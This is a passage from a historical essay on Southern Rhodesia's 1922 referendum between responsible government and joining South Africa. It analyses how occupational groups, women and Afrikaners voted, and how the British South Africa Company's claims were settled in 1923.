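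An editorial in the New Zealand Herald that August, *Future of Rhodesia*, said finance would probably make the Union's offer more attractive. That advantage was uncertain because the grant depended on the Union's own finances. Settlers who voted for the Union to escape an uncertain debt would also take on a share of its financial problems. Michell, the Company director, had written to Chaplin in December 1921 that South Africa was paying for ten years of extravagance. He expected new taxes and thought the government would struggle to borrow large sums in London.

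### Language, jobs and labour

The Union had two official languages, English and Dutch, and Rhodesia would have to treat them equally. The terms guaranteed the rights of existing civil servants but did not offer railway workers the same assurance. The railway workers' position would depend on when the existing railway companies closed. After that, they would work under the same conditions as other Union railway employees, with their pension rights secured.

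Keller objected to those conditions because a South African law of 1912 restricted railway workers' right to strike, promotion would depend on speaking both languages, and a man accused of an offence could face a railway board as well as a court. Nothing guaranteed that pay would stay at the higher Rhodesian level. After the men petitioned, the authorities extended the civil servants' guarantees to them. The press published a circular from the railway's general manager on 3 October, about three weeks before the vote.

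White employers worried about losing African workers to the gold mines of the Rand, around Johannesburg, which paid more than Rhodesian mines and farms did. The Union therefore promised that no other province could organise recruiting in Rhodesia. Lee describes the guarantee as a ban on recruiting workers north of latitude 22° South for the Rand. That line is close to Rhodesia's southern border, so the ban covered almost the whole country.

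The New Zealand Herald presented the ban on recruiters as protecting Africans from losing their "primitive virtues" as casual labourers in the towns. Rhodesian employers would have benefited most, because they could go on paying less. But the ban applied only to recruiters, and a man who wanted Rand wages could still travel south on his own. Lee points out that Rhodesia could no longer have stopped him once it joined the Union.

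### What the Union would have paid the Company

The Union agreed to pay the Company £6,215,000 if Rhodesia joined by the end of March 1924, with 5 per cent interest from the end of March 1922 until that date. Two years' simple interest would have raised the total to about £6.84 million.

Rönnbäck and Broberg describe the price as payment for the Company's railway rights and the unalienated land, with the Company keeping the minerals. The Press Association summary gives the same sum but also includes public buildings, telegraphs and telephones in the purchase. According to the summary, the Union planned to acquire the minerals "as soon as circumstances permit". This is consistent with Rönnbäck and Broberg's account, because the Union had thought the Company's price for the minerals too high and so left them out of the first purchase.

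After the 1918 judgment the Company had no unalienated land to sell, only a claim to recover its deficits. A buyer could not use the land freely until it had dealt with that claim, so the Company was in effect selling the claim.

One newspaper gave the area of the Union's purchase as 66 million acres, and another gave it as 65 million. Both figures are close to the Rhodesia Herald's 1921 combined total for unalienated land and African reserves, so the purchase probably included the reserves.

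Rönnbäck and Broberg say the Company expected substantially more money from the Union than from responsible government. The Union did offer more cash, but its price also covered the Company's railway interests, which the Company would keep under responsible government. The Cave award was £4,435,225 before deductions. If the Union's price covered that award in full, only about £1.78 million remained for the railways, telegraphs and public buildings.

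The Union's offer was attractive mainly because the Company would receive the money directly instead of over many years, with interest, and would avoid the argument over deductions.

### Who wanted Rhodesia in the Union

Smuts wanted Rhodesian votes as well as territory. Davies puts his majority at 22 after the election of February 1921, and by-elections had reduced it to 8 by 1924. Davies thinks all ten Rhodesian members would have supported Smuts against the Nationalists, even those who had opposed joining the Union. He admits this is speculative, but most Rhodesian voters were of British descent and hostile to Afrikaner nationalism, so Smuts could reasonably expect their support. That would explain why he offered three times as many seats as the formula gave. Under his offer, the Union would also take over the Rhodesian railways and help develop Beira, the port in Portuguese East Africa.

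The Company's directors wanted a quick sale and a government they could trust with their remaining assets. Several of them feared what Coghlan's colleagues might do, even with special protection for the Company's minerals. Mining companies had similar fears. According to Lee, Unionists believed that the "wild men" of the Responsible Government Association would tax companies heavily enough to damage mining and commerce. Farmers and white workers could easily outvote mine owners in a Rhodesian assembly, while mining companies had much more influence in the Union. Lee cites evidence that South African capitalists also wanted Rhodesia to join the Union.

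British officials had their own reasons to favour joining the Union. Some had long doubted that so few settlers should govern so many Africans, and joining would relieve them of that decision. It would also give the Company a buyer and probably spare Britain another court case over the deficits. The New Zealand Herald reported a confident belief that Rhodesian members would strengthen the Union's pro-British parties against those who wanted to leave the empire.

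The objection to settler rule was a weak reason for choosing the Union, however, because white voters dominated its parliament too. Joining would have placed Africans in Rhodesia under a larger settler electorate instead of a small one. They would also have lost the British veto in the draft constitution, which was limited but applied to discriminatory laws.

### Why the Company hid its help

At an extraordinary meeting at the end of July, the directors openly recommended that shareholders support joining the Union, and the price in the published agreement showed why. But they hid their help to the campaign in Rhodesia. Malcolm told Chaplin that the Company should assist the Unionists "quietly through the Goldfields", a mining group that Rhodes had helped to found, and added, "It would not do for us to appear in the matter."

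The Company kept its funding of the Unionists secret because the 1920 election had shown how little voters trusted it. If it funded them openly, their opponents could present a vote for the Union as a vote for the Company's sale. British officials had the same fear. The historian Ronald Hyam, whom Lee quotes, writes that they hoped the Company would not run a press campaign "with their usual clumsiness". Secrecy was also risky, because discovery would confirm what many settlers already suspected.

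### What neither offer asked Africans

In May 1922 an MP, Major Barnes, asked Churchill how the government would find out the wishes of Southern Rhodesia's 900,000 Africans. Churchill replied that the voters would be those who could vote for the Legislative Council. He said that either the draft constitution or the Union government would safeguard African "interests", but he did not mention any way for Africans to express their wishes (Hansard).

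Neither government had asked Africans whether they wanted the Company to leave, who should replace it or what should happen to the land. The ballot did not include direct British rule, although that was the most obvious alternative for people who had no votes in either parliament. In the Press Association's summary of the Union terms, Africans appear only as labour that other provinces could not recruit.

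Africans' formal right to buy land on the same terms as anyone else dated from Company rule and was still in the constitution in 1930 (Hansard, 1930). It had made little practical difference. In June 1922 a member of the Commons cited the Chief Native Commissioner, the head of African administration, as saying that eight Africans owned land. When the member asked Churchill to help more Africans acquire it, Churchill said he did not think he could do so (Hansard). He added that, while preparing the draft constitution, the government had considered a proposal to set aside districts where only Africans could buy land.

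## The campaign and the vote of 27 October 1922

Responsible government won by 8,774 votes to 5,989, with 93 invalid ballot papers. Turnout was 79 per cent, with 14,856 of the 18,810 registered voters casting ballots. The winning votes made up 59.4 per cent of the valid total, but they came from fewer than half of the registered voters and about 1 per cent of the colony's population.

The returns show votes for only two choices, but some summaries, including South African History Online's *27 October 1922* and Mafukidze's *1922 referendum*, list keeping the Company as a third. The mistake may come from the 1920 election, when some candidates did stand for continued Company rule. By 1922 the Company's directors wanted to leave and had recommended joining the Union. According to Mafukidze, they learned on 6 November that voters had rejected this.

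Responsible government won by a clear majority of 2,785 votes. If 1,393 of its voters, about one in six, had chosen the Union instead, the Union would have won by a single vote. Those voters would have made up just over 9 per cent of all valid votes. A change of mind among voters in two or three large occupations could have reversed the result, so historians have tried to work out how each group voted.

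Twelve of the 13 constituencies chose responsible government. Its share ranged from 68 per cent in Bulawayo North to just under 52 per cent in Victoria and the Midlands. Only Marandellas, a farming district south-east of Salisbury, voted for the Union, by 443 to 433. Davies points out that the three Bulawayo constituencies produced a combined majority of 1,107 and the two Salisbury ones 603. Those five supplied 61 per cent of the national majority, while the other eight produced an average majority of only about 130 votes.

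### Money, newspapers and employers

The Unionists had more money than their opponents. Lee traces their funds to South Africa, the Company and local mining companies. An organiser from Smuts's South African Party also came to Rhodesia to help with propaganda. Two South African magnates, Abe Bailey and Joel, tried to win Coghlan over by promising him a seat in the Union cabinet, but he disliked union too much to be tempted.

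The Unionists had more success with John McChlery, the only candidate of the farmers' movement to win a seat in 1914. He had gone to London with Coghlan but returned unenthusiastic about the draft constitution, and in May 1922 Coghlan asked him to resign from the party. Lee suggests that Unionist persuasion may have contributed to his change of mind.

Most of the press also favoured the Union. W. D. Gale, who wrote the history of the colony's main newspaper company, denied that it ran a campaign. Lee finds that it did, and that its reporting was strongly biased but changed few votes. One reason may be that the Responsible Government Association had never relied on the newspapers. Lowry quotes Ethel Tawse Jollie complaining in 1918 that the country had no independent press. She built the Association through local branches and public meetings instead. By December 1918 the Resident Commissioner,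 Britain's official observer in the colony, thought it was becoming a political organisation "of some importance". Lee later told Lowry that Tawse Jollie's organising ability accounted for some of the campaign's success.

Some employers put pressure on their staff. At Wankie Colliery the general manager, A. R. Thomson, an active Unionist, got the Association's local secretary to resign, but Wankie still voted for responsible government by 152 to 20. The Association's branch at Banket reported that a board in London had instructed the staff of a local mine to vote for the Union.

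Pressure from employers may have worked at Umvuma, a mining village in the Midlands that voted for the Union by 189 to 147. Willoughby's Consolidated, a large landowning company, owned most of the plots and buildings there, controlled the rents and rates, and leased the mines it owned to small operators. Lee thinks this dependence partly explains the vote, although the farmers who voted at Umvuma would probably have supported the Union anyway. J. G. McDonald, a leading Unionist, complained afterwards that employers had not pressed their workers hard enough. Chaplin, the Company's Administrator, concluded that loyalty to employers in such matters was "a thing of the past".

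Three days after the vote, Chaplin wrote to Smuts to explain the defeat. He said the Unionists had money but were poorly organised in Salisbury and lacked enthusiasm and good speakers. In his view, they had appealed to reasonable people, who were unfortunately a minority of the electorate. He also accused the other side of unscrupulous tactics, and the Association's own letters mention "trained hecklers". But the voters had just rejected Smuts's offer, so Chaplin had a reason, when writing to him, to blame the speakers and the audience rather than the offer.

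### Smuts, the Rand and the fear of Afrikaner rule

Since 1921, McDonald had wanted Smuts to visit because he thought Smuts would win over the "wobblers". Smuts came in August 1922 and made a considerable impression, but according to Lee it had worn off by October. Smuts then sent the voters a last-minute address that strongly criticised the draft constitution, but this only made more of them hostile to the Union.

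Smuts expected the Union to become for Africa what the United States had become for North America, and he described Rhodesia's entry as "another day's march on the high road of destiny" (Mlombo, 2017, *Southern Rhodesia’s relationship with South Africa, 1923-1953*). This vision had no obvious appeal for settlers who wanted to govern themselves.

White workers had particular reason to distrust Smuts because his government had forcibly put down a strike by white miners on the Rand earlier that year. In April Jack Keller, the railway workers' leader, published a list of the occasions on which Smuts's opponents had been shot. It began with the strike of 1913, after which the authorities illegally deported labour leaders, went on to the killings of Africans at Port Elizabeth and Bulhoek, and ended with the Rand strike. "The foot-steps of the Prime Minister drip with blood," Keller wrote. The South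 African Labour Party had allied itself with the Nationalists against Smuts, and Rhodesian trade unionists did not want to help him by sending ten more supporters to his parliament.

The Association's supporters also feared that the Nationalists might one day replace Smuts. Mlombo describes a widespread belief among English-speaking settlers that Afrikaners would always want a republic. Many also expected the Union to send its landless poor whites north, and the Association told voters that much of the promised £500,000 a year would be spent on farms for these poor whites. Davies notes that Nationalists in South Africa predicted the opposite, that Rhodesia would keep poor whites out and bring in settlers from England to strengthen Smuts's party. The published terms gave little support to either prediction.

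Fear of the Union's language rules had a firmer basis. Most junior civil servants were English-speaking, and a clerk or policeman who spoke only English could lose promotion to a man who also spoke Dutch. Because the issue combined national feeling with a direct threat to careers, it is hard to say which moved a particular voter.

### How Lee reconstructed the vote

Nobody surveyed the voters, and the ballot was secret. The Resident Commissioner made the only contemporary estimate for the whole electorate on 9 October, predicting a turnout of 62 per cent, with 70 per cent of votes for responsible government. Both figures proved quite wrong, though Lee thinks that occupational groups other than the railwaymen voted roughly as the Commissioner expected.

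Lee's own method had three steps:

1. She went through the voters' rolls, which recorded occupations, and counted the farmers, miners, artisans, civil servants, railwaymen and others in each constituency.
2. She did the same for individual polling stations and compared the counts with how those stations voted.
3. She estimated how each occupation had divided and checked whether the estimates would reproduce the results in two Bulawayo constituencies.

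The comparison works best where nearly everyone belonged to the same group. At Wildebeeste Laagte, 40 of the 41 people on the roll were Afrikaners, and the vote was 40 to 1 for the Union. If the people on the roll were the ones who voted, at least 39 of the Afrikaners must have chosen the Union.

Few places were so uniform, and people did not always vote where the roll listed them. Enkeldoorn had 100 names on its roll but recorded 213 votes, because farmers from outlying areas voted in the village. Some of the returns are also estimates by the Association's own polling agents, who knew their neighbours well but could not see the ballot papers. One reported that 13 or possibly 14 of the 87 votes at Chipinga were for his side.

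Even an accurate return shows only how a place voted, not how each group within it voted. Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for estimating how groups voted from totals like these. For example, Raylton, Bulawayo's railway suburb, voted 214 to 196 for the Union, and railwaymen made up 203 of the 386 names on its roll, or 53 per cent. If they made up the same share of those who voted, about 216 railwaymen and 194 other people took part. The railwaymen could then have cast anywhere from 2 to all 196 of the votes for responsible government, depending on how the others voted.

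Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how Raylton's other residents voted. Responsible government won about 70 per cent of the vote in the rest of Bulawayo South, the constituency that included Raylton. If Raylton's other residents voted the same way, only about 28 per cent of its railwaymen supported responsible government. The assumption is reasonable, and the resulting estimate supports Lee's belief that most railwaymen chose the Union, but the returns cannot prove it.

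Her estimates of support by occupation look impressive when checked against the results in the two Bulawayo constituencies. She estimated that 80 per cent of artisans and clerks, 75 per cent of civil servants, 60 per cent of people in commerce, half of the professional men and 40 per cent of railwaymen supported responsible government. Those figures would have given it 67 per cent of the vote in Bulawayo North, where it won 68, and 64 per cent in Bulawayo South, almost exactly its actual share.

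But she had already lowered the figure for commerce from the Resident Commissioner's 80 per cent to 60 because it fitted better, and other combinations would fit too. In Bulawayo South, raising the railwaymen's support from 40 to 60 per cent would add 68 votes to the prediction, and lowering the artisans' from 80 to 64 per cent would remove about the same number. The check shows that her estimates are possible and rules out some very different ones, but it cannot confirm the percentage for any single occupation.

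The polling stations in the table are among the clearest examples from her study.

| Polling station | Main group of voters | For responsible government | For the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam & Motor | Miners and artisans | 105 | 55 |
| Shamva Mine | Miners and artisans | 161 | 120 |
| Concession | Maize farmers | 59 | 12 |
| Mazoe | Maize farmers, with some miners | 60 | 28 |
| Nyabira | Tobacco farmers | 2 | 55 |
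| Bembesi | Ranchers | 2 | 20 |
| Chipinga (agent's estimate) | Afrikaner farmers | 13 | 74 |
| Raylton | Railwaymen | 196 | 214 |

### Artisans, clerks and civil servants

Artisans and white miners made up about a quarter of the male settlers. In earlier elections they had often followed their employers, but they had been forming trade unions since 1916 and now voted as a separate group. Support for responsible government was among the strongest in constituencies with many of these workers, such as Hartley and Bulawayo South. Voters at the larger mines generally supported it too. Those at a few small mines, including Antelope and Jessie, narrowly favoured joining the Union of South Africa, and Lee cannot tell whether managers had pressured them.

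These workers had financial reasons to oppose joining the Union. Wages in Rhodesia were about ten per cent higher than in South Africa, and joining would eventually have ended their exemption from income tax. According to Chaplin, trade unionists also reasoned that they should vote against the Union because most merchants, company representatives and employers were for it.

Civil servants had formed the Public Services Association in 1919 to protect themselves if the government changed. It asked both sides to guarantee existing conditions. It also asked the Unionists for assurances about bilingualism and for the right of officials to retire on a full pension if the Union tried to transfer them. Both sides agreed to all these requests. The formal promises gave officials little reason to prefer one side, but under responsible government nobody would need Dutch or face a posting to the Free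 State. McDonald reported that a large majority of civil servants and police had voted for responsible government, and Chaplin shared his view. McDonald had no reason to exaggerate his opponents' support.

### Farmers and Afrikaners

Farmers had begun the movement for self-government, but the Resident Commissioner expected only 40 per cent of them to vote for it in 1922. Lee attributes this fall in support largely to what the farmers produced and where they sold it.

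Tobacco growers depended on South Africa, which was encouraging its own farmers to grow cigarette tobacco and taxing Rhodesian tobacco. Joining the Union would remove the tax. Lee gives this as the main reason for the vote in Marandellas, the leading tobacco district, although McChlery's conversion may have influenced some of the farmers who had elected him in 1914.

Ranchers were in worse trouble. Cattle prices had collapsed, and the drought of 1922 forced ranchers to sell animals that hardly anyone would buy. The colony could not export tinned or frozen meat, Northern Rhodesia restricted the movement of cattle on health grounds, and ranchers had limited access to the markets of Kimberley and the Rand. They hoped that joining the Union would open those markets.

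Maize growers had little to gain from joining the Union, because they sold most of their crop overseas. They feared that South African farmers would use cheap northbound railway rates to flood the Rhodesian market in years of surplus. They also needed many African workers and worried about losing them to the Rand. In the Mazoe district, the centre of maize farming, most of the farming stations voted for responsible government. The exception was Benridge Farm, where the Union won by 14 votes to 5.

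Neighbouring farmers who sold different crops voted differently, which is good evidence that markets mattered. The evidence is weaker for the ranchers. Lee lists three ranching stations in the Western constituency that together voted 46 to 20 for the Union, but 59 per cent of the 1,030 people who voted in the constituency chose responsible government.

The Association's warnings about Afrikaner rule won English-speaking voters but drove the Afrikaners who had voted for Coghlan in 1920 towards the Union. That year the National Party in South Africa had told its Rhodesian followers to support the Association, because more English-speaking voters in the Union would help Smuts. The party still opposed Rhodesia's entry in 1922 but issued no such instruction, and Coghlan vetoed a proposal to ask for one. L. P. Raaff, the grandson of a well-known pioneer, resigned from the Association because he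 thought hostility to his nationality had become part of its platform. An agent in Marandellas reported that others were leaving for the same reason.

Lee suggests that Afrikaners could account for almost half of the votes for union with South Africa, which is probably too high. The Dutch Reformed Church, to which most of them belonged, had 6,537 members in the colony in 1921, including children. If its members were on the voters' roll in the same proportion as other settlers and turned out at the same rate, they cast about 2,900 votes. Nearly all of them would have had to vote for union to supply half of its total, and at Enkeldoorn, the main Afrikaner centre, 80 people voted for responsible government. Lee also notes that the literacy test kept some Afrikaners off the roll.

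New voters also complicate her comparison with 1920. The side opposed to responsible government won 39.4 per cent in 1920 and 40.6 per cent in 1922, and she argues that large numbers of voters moved between the parties despite these similar totals. But fewer than 7,000 people voted in 1920, when one seat was uncontested, and more than twice as many voted in 1922. Probably half or more of the referendum's voters had not voted in 1920, so some of the change she describes must have come from them rather than from people who changed sides.

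### Women voters

The roll listed 6,457 women, just over a third of the names. The Resident Commissioner expected three-quarters of them to vote for responsible government. Chaplin and McDonald believed that women had supported it heavily, and Chaplin put this down to "anti-Dutch feeling".

Lee prefers a more practical explanation. The Association had championed votes for women, and Coghlan had introduced the measure himself. The Association's best-known organiser sat in the Legislative Council. In South Africa women could neither vote nor sit in parliament, and they gained the vote only in 1930. The Unionists promised that Rhodesian women would keep the vote, but many doubted it. Some wives also disagreed with their husbands. Godfrey Huggins, the future prime minister, favoured the Union while his wife campaigned for responsible government.

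If the three-quarters estimate was right and women turned out at the same rate as men, women provided more than nine-tenths of the majority for responsible government. They would have cast about 5,068 of the 14,763 valid votes, with 3,801 for responsible government and 1,267 for the Union. That leaves men divided by about 4,973 to 4,722, a majority of only 251 for responsible government. If 78 per cent of women supported it rather than 75, most men must have voted for the Union.

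The comparison between men's and women's votes depends on an estimate that an official made before the referendum. He overestimated support for responsible government across the electorate by more than ten percentage points. If he overestimated women's support by the same amount, about 57 per cent of men supported it too, and the sexes differed little.

Lee's figures for Bulawayo barely test the 75 to 25 split among women in favour of responsible government, though she thinks they confirm it. She seems to have counted most wives under their husbands' occupations. Her calculation counts only 103 women separately among more than 1,700 voters in Bulawayo North, and none in Bulawayo South. Lowering women's support from 75 to 60 per cent would change the prediction by about 15 votes. The belief that women strongly favoured responsible government therefore rests mainly on the opinions of politicians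 at the time. The agreement between politicians on both sides is some evidence, but none of them had seen the ballots.

### African, Coloured and Indian voters

Mafukidze puts the number of Africans on the roll at about 60, too few to affect the outcome. In August 1921 the Bantu Vigilance Society had tried to influence the terms, petitioning for Africans to keep the right to vote, for the High Commissioner to keep his influence and for the government to set up Native Councils. The draft constitution partly preserved the High Commissioner's influence, but Britain could guarantee nothing if the country joined the Union. In 1923 the Association claimed that African voters had unanimously supported it, although a church newspaper had reported that some Africans were asking members of the English church to vote for the Union.

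The Zimbabwean writer Lawrence Vambe, whom Mafukidze quotes, remembered the hopes behind those votes. Some educated Africans believed that a franchise without a formal colour bar would make them full citizens, and they trusted Britain to use its veto on their behalf. Coghlan gave similar assurances to Coloured voters at meetings held for them. The Association's workers described Coloured and Indian voters as "solid" for responsible government, and Indians promised money to the campaign.

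### Did railwaymen and civil servants decide it?

Davies argues that the Union lost because its terms did not give railwaymen and civil servants enough security. He counts about 2,000 railwaymen and 2,150 civil servants and estimates that, with their wives, they formed roughly 40 per cent of the electorate. He believes the Union would have won the referendum by more than 2,785 votes if it had won over 80 per cent of the civil servants and half of the railwaymen.

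He took those numbers from an official yearbook published in 1930, by which time both services may have grown. The Resident Commissioner's figures for 1922 show 1,370 railwaymen and 1,784 public servants on the roll, a total of 3,154 men. Lee's count from the rolls totals 3,141. If these men had wives on the roll at the usual ratio of about 52 women to 100 men, the two groups and their wives made up roughly a quarter of the electorate. If Lee's count already includes the wives, as her treatment of Bulawayo suggests, the share was only 17 per cent.

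Davies's argument can be tested against the 1,393 votes the Union needed to gain from its opponents. If both groups turned out at the national rate and 75 per cent of civil servants voted for responsible government, raising the Union's share of civil servants' votes from 25 to 80 per cent would have moved about 770 men's votes. If their wives voted with them, the number rises to about 1,170, still more than 200 short.

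The railwaymen would have had to supply the rest. Before the final weeks of the campaign, the Resident Commissioner thought 85 per cent of them favoured responsible government. If they voted that way, an even split would have moved about 570 more votes to the Union, including those of wives. The Union would then have won by about 700 votes, a much smaller margin than Davies's. If Lee is right that 60 per cent of railwaymen voted for the Union, an even split would have reduced its vote, and Davies's argument fails.

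Evidence from beyond Raylton also supports Lee's view. The Bulawayo Chronicle reported a late movement of railwaymen towards the Union on polling day, which the Resident Commissioner had expected. He attributed it to two representatives of the South African Railways, one of them the general manager's personal secretary, who toured the line in October and held private meetings. A secret Unionist memorandum of 1923 warned that relaunching the party under another name would probably lose it the railway vote, which implies that the Unionists believed they had that vote.

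However, a newspaper report from Salisbury after the referendum said that most railwaymen had opposed the Union, and as late as 6 October a meeting in Bulawayo had backed the Association almost unanimously. Raylton, the one railway suburb whose vote is known, accounted for only about a sixth of the railwaymen by Lee's count, and she found no separate returns for those in Salisbury or Umtali. Even so, the Unionists' private assessment is better evidence than a single newspaper report, and it agrees with the Raylton vote.

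Nobody recorded what the two visitors said at their meetings. Lee thinks they talked about pay and prospects. South African rates were 3s. 3d. a day lower, but most of the men there earned piecework bonuses that made up the difference, and a larger railway offered more chances of promotion. The Association had also promised to cut railway charges, and its speakers talked of savings of £500,000. Farmers and miners wanted lower charges, but railwaymen could reasonably wonder whether the savings would come out of their wages.

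On the assumptions above, civil servants and their wives gave responsible government a lead of about 1,070 votes, nearly two-fifths of its majority. Civil servants were therefore important to the result but did not decide it alone. Railwaymen probably reduced the majority.

### Interests and identity

Lee wrote her study partly to challenge the view that "British instincts" had decided the result. She accepts that they contributed but treats economic interests as the main reason people voted as they did. Later historians have given more weight to identity. Cussans's *Whiteness is not enough* uses newspapers and letters from the campaign to argue that white Southern Rhodesians saw themselves as distinct from white South Africans. Mlombo gives several reasons why voters rejected the Union, but puts hostility to Afrikaners first. Vambe also thought anti-Boer feeling was decisive, especially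 among artisans and junior civil servants.

The railwaymen are the best evidence for Lee's argument. About 90 per cent of those at Raylton were British, and their union's leaders loathed Smuts, yet most of the men seem to have accepted his offer once they had assurances about their jobs. Tobacco and maize farmers also tended to vote differently from each other, although many came from similar backgrounds. National feeling alone cannot explain either pattern.

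The Afrikaners' switch of sides is harder to explain by economics. Those who were ranchers had the same problems as their English-speaking neighbours, but Raaff and others left the Association because it had insulted them. Settlers of British descent who had come from South Africa were also divided. According to one observer, most of those from the Cape favoured the Union, while those from Natal were all against it. Unless the two groups worked in very different occupations, their experience of South Africa probably mattered more than their incomes.

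Newspapers and letters show how politically active settlers described themselves, which voting figures do not. But both sides were trying to win votes, and the Association had good reason to tell its audiences that they were a separate people. Lowry calls Tawse Jollie's *The Real Rhodesia* the first work to claim a Rhodesian identity distinct from that of both Britons and English-speaking South Africans. She published it in 1924, after helping to lead the winning campaign in the referendum. In 1921 more of the white population had been born in South Africa than in Britain, so the campaign may have strengthened the feeling of difference as well as drawn on it.

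The two explanations probably account for different parts of the result. Most voters were English-speaking and wary of Afrikaner power, which gave responsible government an advantage throughout the country. Jobs, taxes and markets help explain why its lead was so much larger among artisans than among ranchers or railwaymen. Language rules fit both explanations, because a rule that offended an English-speaking clerk could also block his promotion.

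Recent work has turned to the consequences of the vote. *When South Africa tried to make Zimbabwe its fifth province* (Nyamunda, 2023) introduces a special issue that reviews a century of scholarship on the referendum and examines the settler state it produced.

Cautious voters, whatever their interests or loyalties, had another reason to choose responsible government. If it failed, the colony could still apply to join the Union, but a province that disliked the Union would have had great difficulty leaving. Tawse Jollie had argued since 1918 that Rhodesians should govern themselves first and negotiate later. In late November 1922, after the vote, McDonald telegraphed the Company that Smuts still meant to keep his offer open and expected the new government to last only two years.

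## The 1923 settlement and what the Company kept

The referendum decided who would govern Southern Rhodesia but not how the Company would recover its administrative deficits. Under the draft constitution, the new colony would pay these off gradually from future sales of unalienated land. William Ormsby-Gore, the junior Colonial Office minister, confirmed this in a Commons reply on 9 April (Hansard, 1923). He added that the Company had challenged the arrangement through a Petition of Right, the procedure for suing the Crown.

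Payment from land sales could have taken decades. The Company's Lands Department collected £35,422 in 1910, and at five times that rate it would have needed 25 years to raise the £4,435,225 that Lord Cave's commission awarded. That sum, paid in 25 equal yearly instalments without interest, would have been worth about £2.5 million in 1923 to an investor who could earn 5 per cent elsewhere.

The settlers did not want to pay sooner, and Coghlan had told Cave's commission that Rhodesians would in no circumstances accept liability for the Company's debts. British ministers wanted to avoid the lawsuit, which Ormsby-Gore expected to last two years. They also wanted the new government to control the unalienated land, which would otherwise remain committed to repaying the Company.

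The directors' bargaining power came from the lawsuit, since they could not have held on to office for long. The Crown could change the charter's administrative terms in October 1924 without their consent.

### The offer of February 1923

In February 1923 the British government declared that it would respect the referendum result. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* describes a secret offer from the same month. Britain would pay the Company £3,750,000 in place of the Cave award, on the day Southern Rhodesia received responsible government. It would also take over the administration of Northern Rhodesia and recognise the Company's ownership of all the minerals there.

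Ormsby-Gore's April reply described only the plan to pay from land sales and did not mention this offer. Two weeks later Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister, told the Commons that responsible government would require a Supplementary Estimate, a request for extra public money (Hansard, 1923).

Northern Rhodesia made the deal more attractive to both sides. The Company did not want to maintain an administration only for that territory, and Ormsby-Gore thought the people there would have resented it. The directors were also worried about the Company's property in the north. In September 1918, less than two months after the land judgment, H. Wilson Fox had warned that the ruling left the Company's northern rights in "considerable uncertainty". The judges had not considered those rights, but some rested on similar concessions from African rulers.

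The Duke of Devonshire, the Colonial Secretary, announced the terms in the Lords on 12 July. He said that the elected members of the Legislative Council had taken part in the talks because only they could speak for the colony's future government, and that they had agreed to make a substantial contribution (Hansard, 1923). Lord Buxton, who had received the paper only moments earlier, believed this would be £2 million. Ormsby-Gore confirmed the figure in the Commons on 23 July (Hansard, 1923).

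The Company's shareholders met the next day. Ormsby-Gore understood that they had accepted unanimously, but Rönnbäck and Broberg, who used reports in the financial press, say that some shareholders objected before the majority agreed. Their account is probably better, since Ormsby-Gore was only repeating what he had heard. The directors consoled themselves that "matters might have been even worse" if they had refused.

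### Four dates

The transfer of power took place in four steps:

- On 12 September 1923 Britain formally annexed Southern Rhodesia. Five years earlier the Privy Council had held that the Crown could own the land without this step.
- On 29 September the Colonial Secretary and the Company signed their agreement.
- On 1 October Southern Rhodesia received responsible government, and Britain paid the Company £3,750,000.
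- On 1 April 1924 Northern Rhodesia became a British protectorate, and the Company stopped governing altogether.

The Company went on administering Northern Rhodesia for six months after September, so *Europe and Africa* cannot be right that Britain annexed it along with Southern Rhodesia that month. Ormsby-Gore explained that the Colonial Office had not had time to plan a new government for the north. Britain agreed to pay the Company up to £50,000 towards the cost of running the territory in 1923–24.

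### Who paid

The colony had to pay its share on 1 January 1924. In return it received the public works and buildings and about 50 million acres of unalienated land, according to Ormsby-Gore's speech of 25 July in Hansard (1923). Because the colony was buying assets, Coghlan could still say that Rhodesians had not taken over the Company's debts. The price, £2 million, was also what he had thought the colony could afford.

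In that speech Ormsby-Gore gave the colony's payment as £2.3 million and Britain's net cost as roughly £1.5 million. The colony's payment was £300,000 more than the figure he had confirmed two days earlier, probably because he was including repayment of Britain's two development loans of £150,000 each, which also appear in Hansard (1922). Without the loans, Britain's share of the payment to the Company was £1.75 million.

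Southern Rhodesia bought the land cheaply. Officials had valued the public works and buildings at about £830,000 in 1918. If they were still worth that much, the colony paid about £1.17 million for the land, or less than sixpence an acre. Fox had valued the Company's land at five shillings an acre in 1912. Buxton congratulated the settlers on a good bargain and pointed out that they could now borrow more cheaply than a year or so before.

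Many Africans lived on this land and paid taxes to the government that was buying it, but nobody represented them in the negotiations. In April an MP named Bonwick had asked whether African occupants could have the first right to buy, in instalments, the land they lived on. Ormsby-Gore replied that nothing prevented Africans from buying land and that he did not think the suggestion would help.

The British government also gave up its claim to the £1,953,826 it had advanced to the Company for war expenses, including the campaign against German East Africa. Almost all of this money was for Northern Rhodesia. The Company had paid back £332,695 as interest, so Britain had not recovered about £1.62 million. Britain also took on Northern Rhodesia's future deficits, whose size Ormsby-Gore said he could hardly foresee.

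### Was it a good price?

| Claim or offer | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The Company's claim | £7,866,000, or about £18 million with interest | Deficits in Southern Rhodesia up to March 1918 |
| Cave award, January 1921 | £4,435,225, without interest | The same deficits, before deductions for land |
| The Union's offer, July 1922 | £6,215,000, plus interest | The unalienated land, railway rights, public buildings and telegraphs in Southern Rhodesia |
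| Settlement, 1923 | £3,750,000, and no repayment of the war advances | The deficits, the unalienated land and the public works, with Northern Rhodesia included |

The cash payment was 48 per cent of the Company's claim before interest and 85 per cent of the Cave award. Buxton thought the Company had been "cut to the bone" and had received the minimum for what it was giving up. His description is fair if the payment is compared with what shareholders had put in. According to *Europe and Africa*, the Company had raised nearly £14.5 million from the public, including loans, and spent it in southern Africa.

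The settlement looks much better when compared with what the Company could have won in court. If the Company had fought for two years and then received the whole Cave award in cash, that money would have been worth about £4.02 million in 1923, discounted at 5 per cent a year. This was only £270,000 more than the Company received by settling, and it would also have had to pay its lawyers and might have lost.

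The Company also avoided a court fight over the deduction for land, which it had put at about £100,000 and Wedgwood at nearly £6 million. As late as 2 July, Wedgwood asked whether the government would deduct 50,000 acres granted to a mining syndicate in 1892, before the Company invaded Matabeleland (Hansard, 1923). Ormsby-Gore told the Commons that the settlement took deductions into account, but that it would take too long to explain how he had arrived at them.

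The value of the cancelled war debt is also uncertain, because Britain and the Company had never agreed how much of it the Company owed. If Britain could have recovered just over a third of the advances, the Company did better in 1923 than if it had received the Cave award in full.

The Union's offer was higher, even if all the war debt is added to the settlement. But the Union would also have acquired the railways, and its agreement did not give the Company secure title to the minerals of Northern Rhodesia. The directors had preferred the Union's terms in 1922, but whether those terms were better depended on the unknown future earnings of the railways and northern minerals.

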